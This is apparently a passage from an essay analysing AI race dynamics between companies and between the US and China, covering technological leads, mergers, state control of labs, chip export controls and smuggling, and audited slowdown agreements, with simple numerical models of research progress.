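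The atomic bomb was a threshold as well, and the United States was the only country past it for four years but did not take over the world. It chose not to try, and early on it had few bombs. The Soviet Union had also survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. So a large technological lead may not be decisive if the leader has too few weapons or is unwilling to use them.

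Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. At 14 points a year, that lead would be 14 to 42 points, larger than any current gap between the leading companies. Nobody knows how many points would decide a war, because the index measures benchmark performance rather than military strength.

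A rival may also act before the leader gets that far. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers what China might do if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months earlier, and mentions strikes on American data centres. Three months is only 3.5 points at the current pace, but China would be reacting to the gap it expected. Slow progress would help by making the gap smaller and leaving more time for negotiation, though it would also leave more time for an attack.

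### Mergers, governments and agreements

The number of actors can change without any research. If three companies score 100, 99 and 90, the leader is 1 point ahead. If the top two merge, the new leader is 10 points ahead of the next company and also has both companies' chips. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first. Keeping such a promise might make a race less dangerous, but it would also leave fewer independent actors.

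Governments could do something similar by force. Bostrom expected states that saw an intelligence explosion coming to monitor the leading projects or take control of them. If the United States took over its leading AI companies, several nearly equal rivals would become one actor. Its nearest competitors would be Chinese developers, who have been about seven months behind on average, a gap of 8 points at the current pace. A government could also fund secret research with taxes, which weakens the objection that a project has to sell its inventions to survive.

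Export controls limit how many experiments foreign followers can run. American restrictions on chip sales to China therefore raise *c* for the American leaders, though they don't affect which American company is ahead. Smuggling partly offsets these restrictions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

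Agreements to slow down could narrow the gap. If both sides stopped their research but knowledge kept spreading at the rate *s* = 1, the follower would close 63% of the gap in a year. That gives the follower a reason to sign, but the leader would have reason to refuse unless it feared losing control of its own AI or being attacked more than losing its lead.

Kokotajlo now works on agreements of this kind. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he wrote with many co-authors, envisages the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race, according to Lawfare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which each country audits the other's data centres and both keep AI progress to a moderate pace. Under this deal, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places it could audit,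 and China could be similarly confident about American chips.

Suppose China secretly used the remaining 1.5% of chips for research while the United States stood still, and that better algorithms would otherwise have gained China 7 points a year. In the Cobb–Douglas case, with the same research labour as before, 1.5% of the experiments would produce 12% of the research, so China would gain almost 1 point a year. If only experiments count, it would gain about 0.1 points a year. An experimental bottleneck would therefore make such an agreement easier to enforce, because a few hidden chips would be of little use even to a country with unlimited AI researchers.
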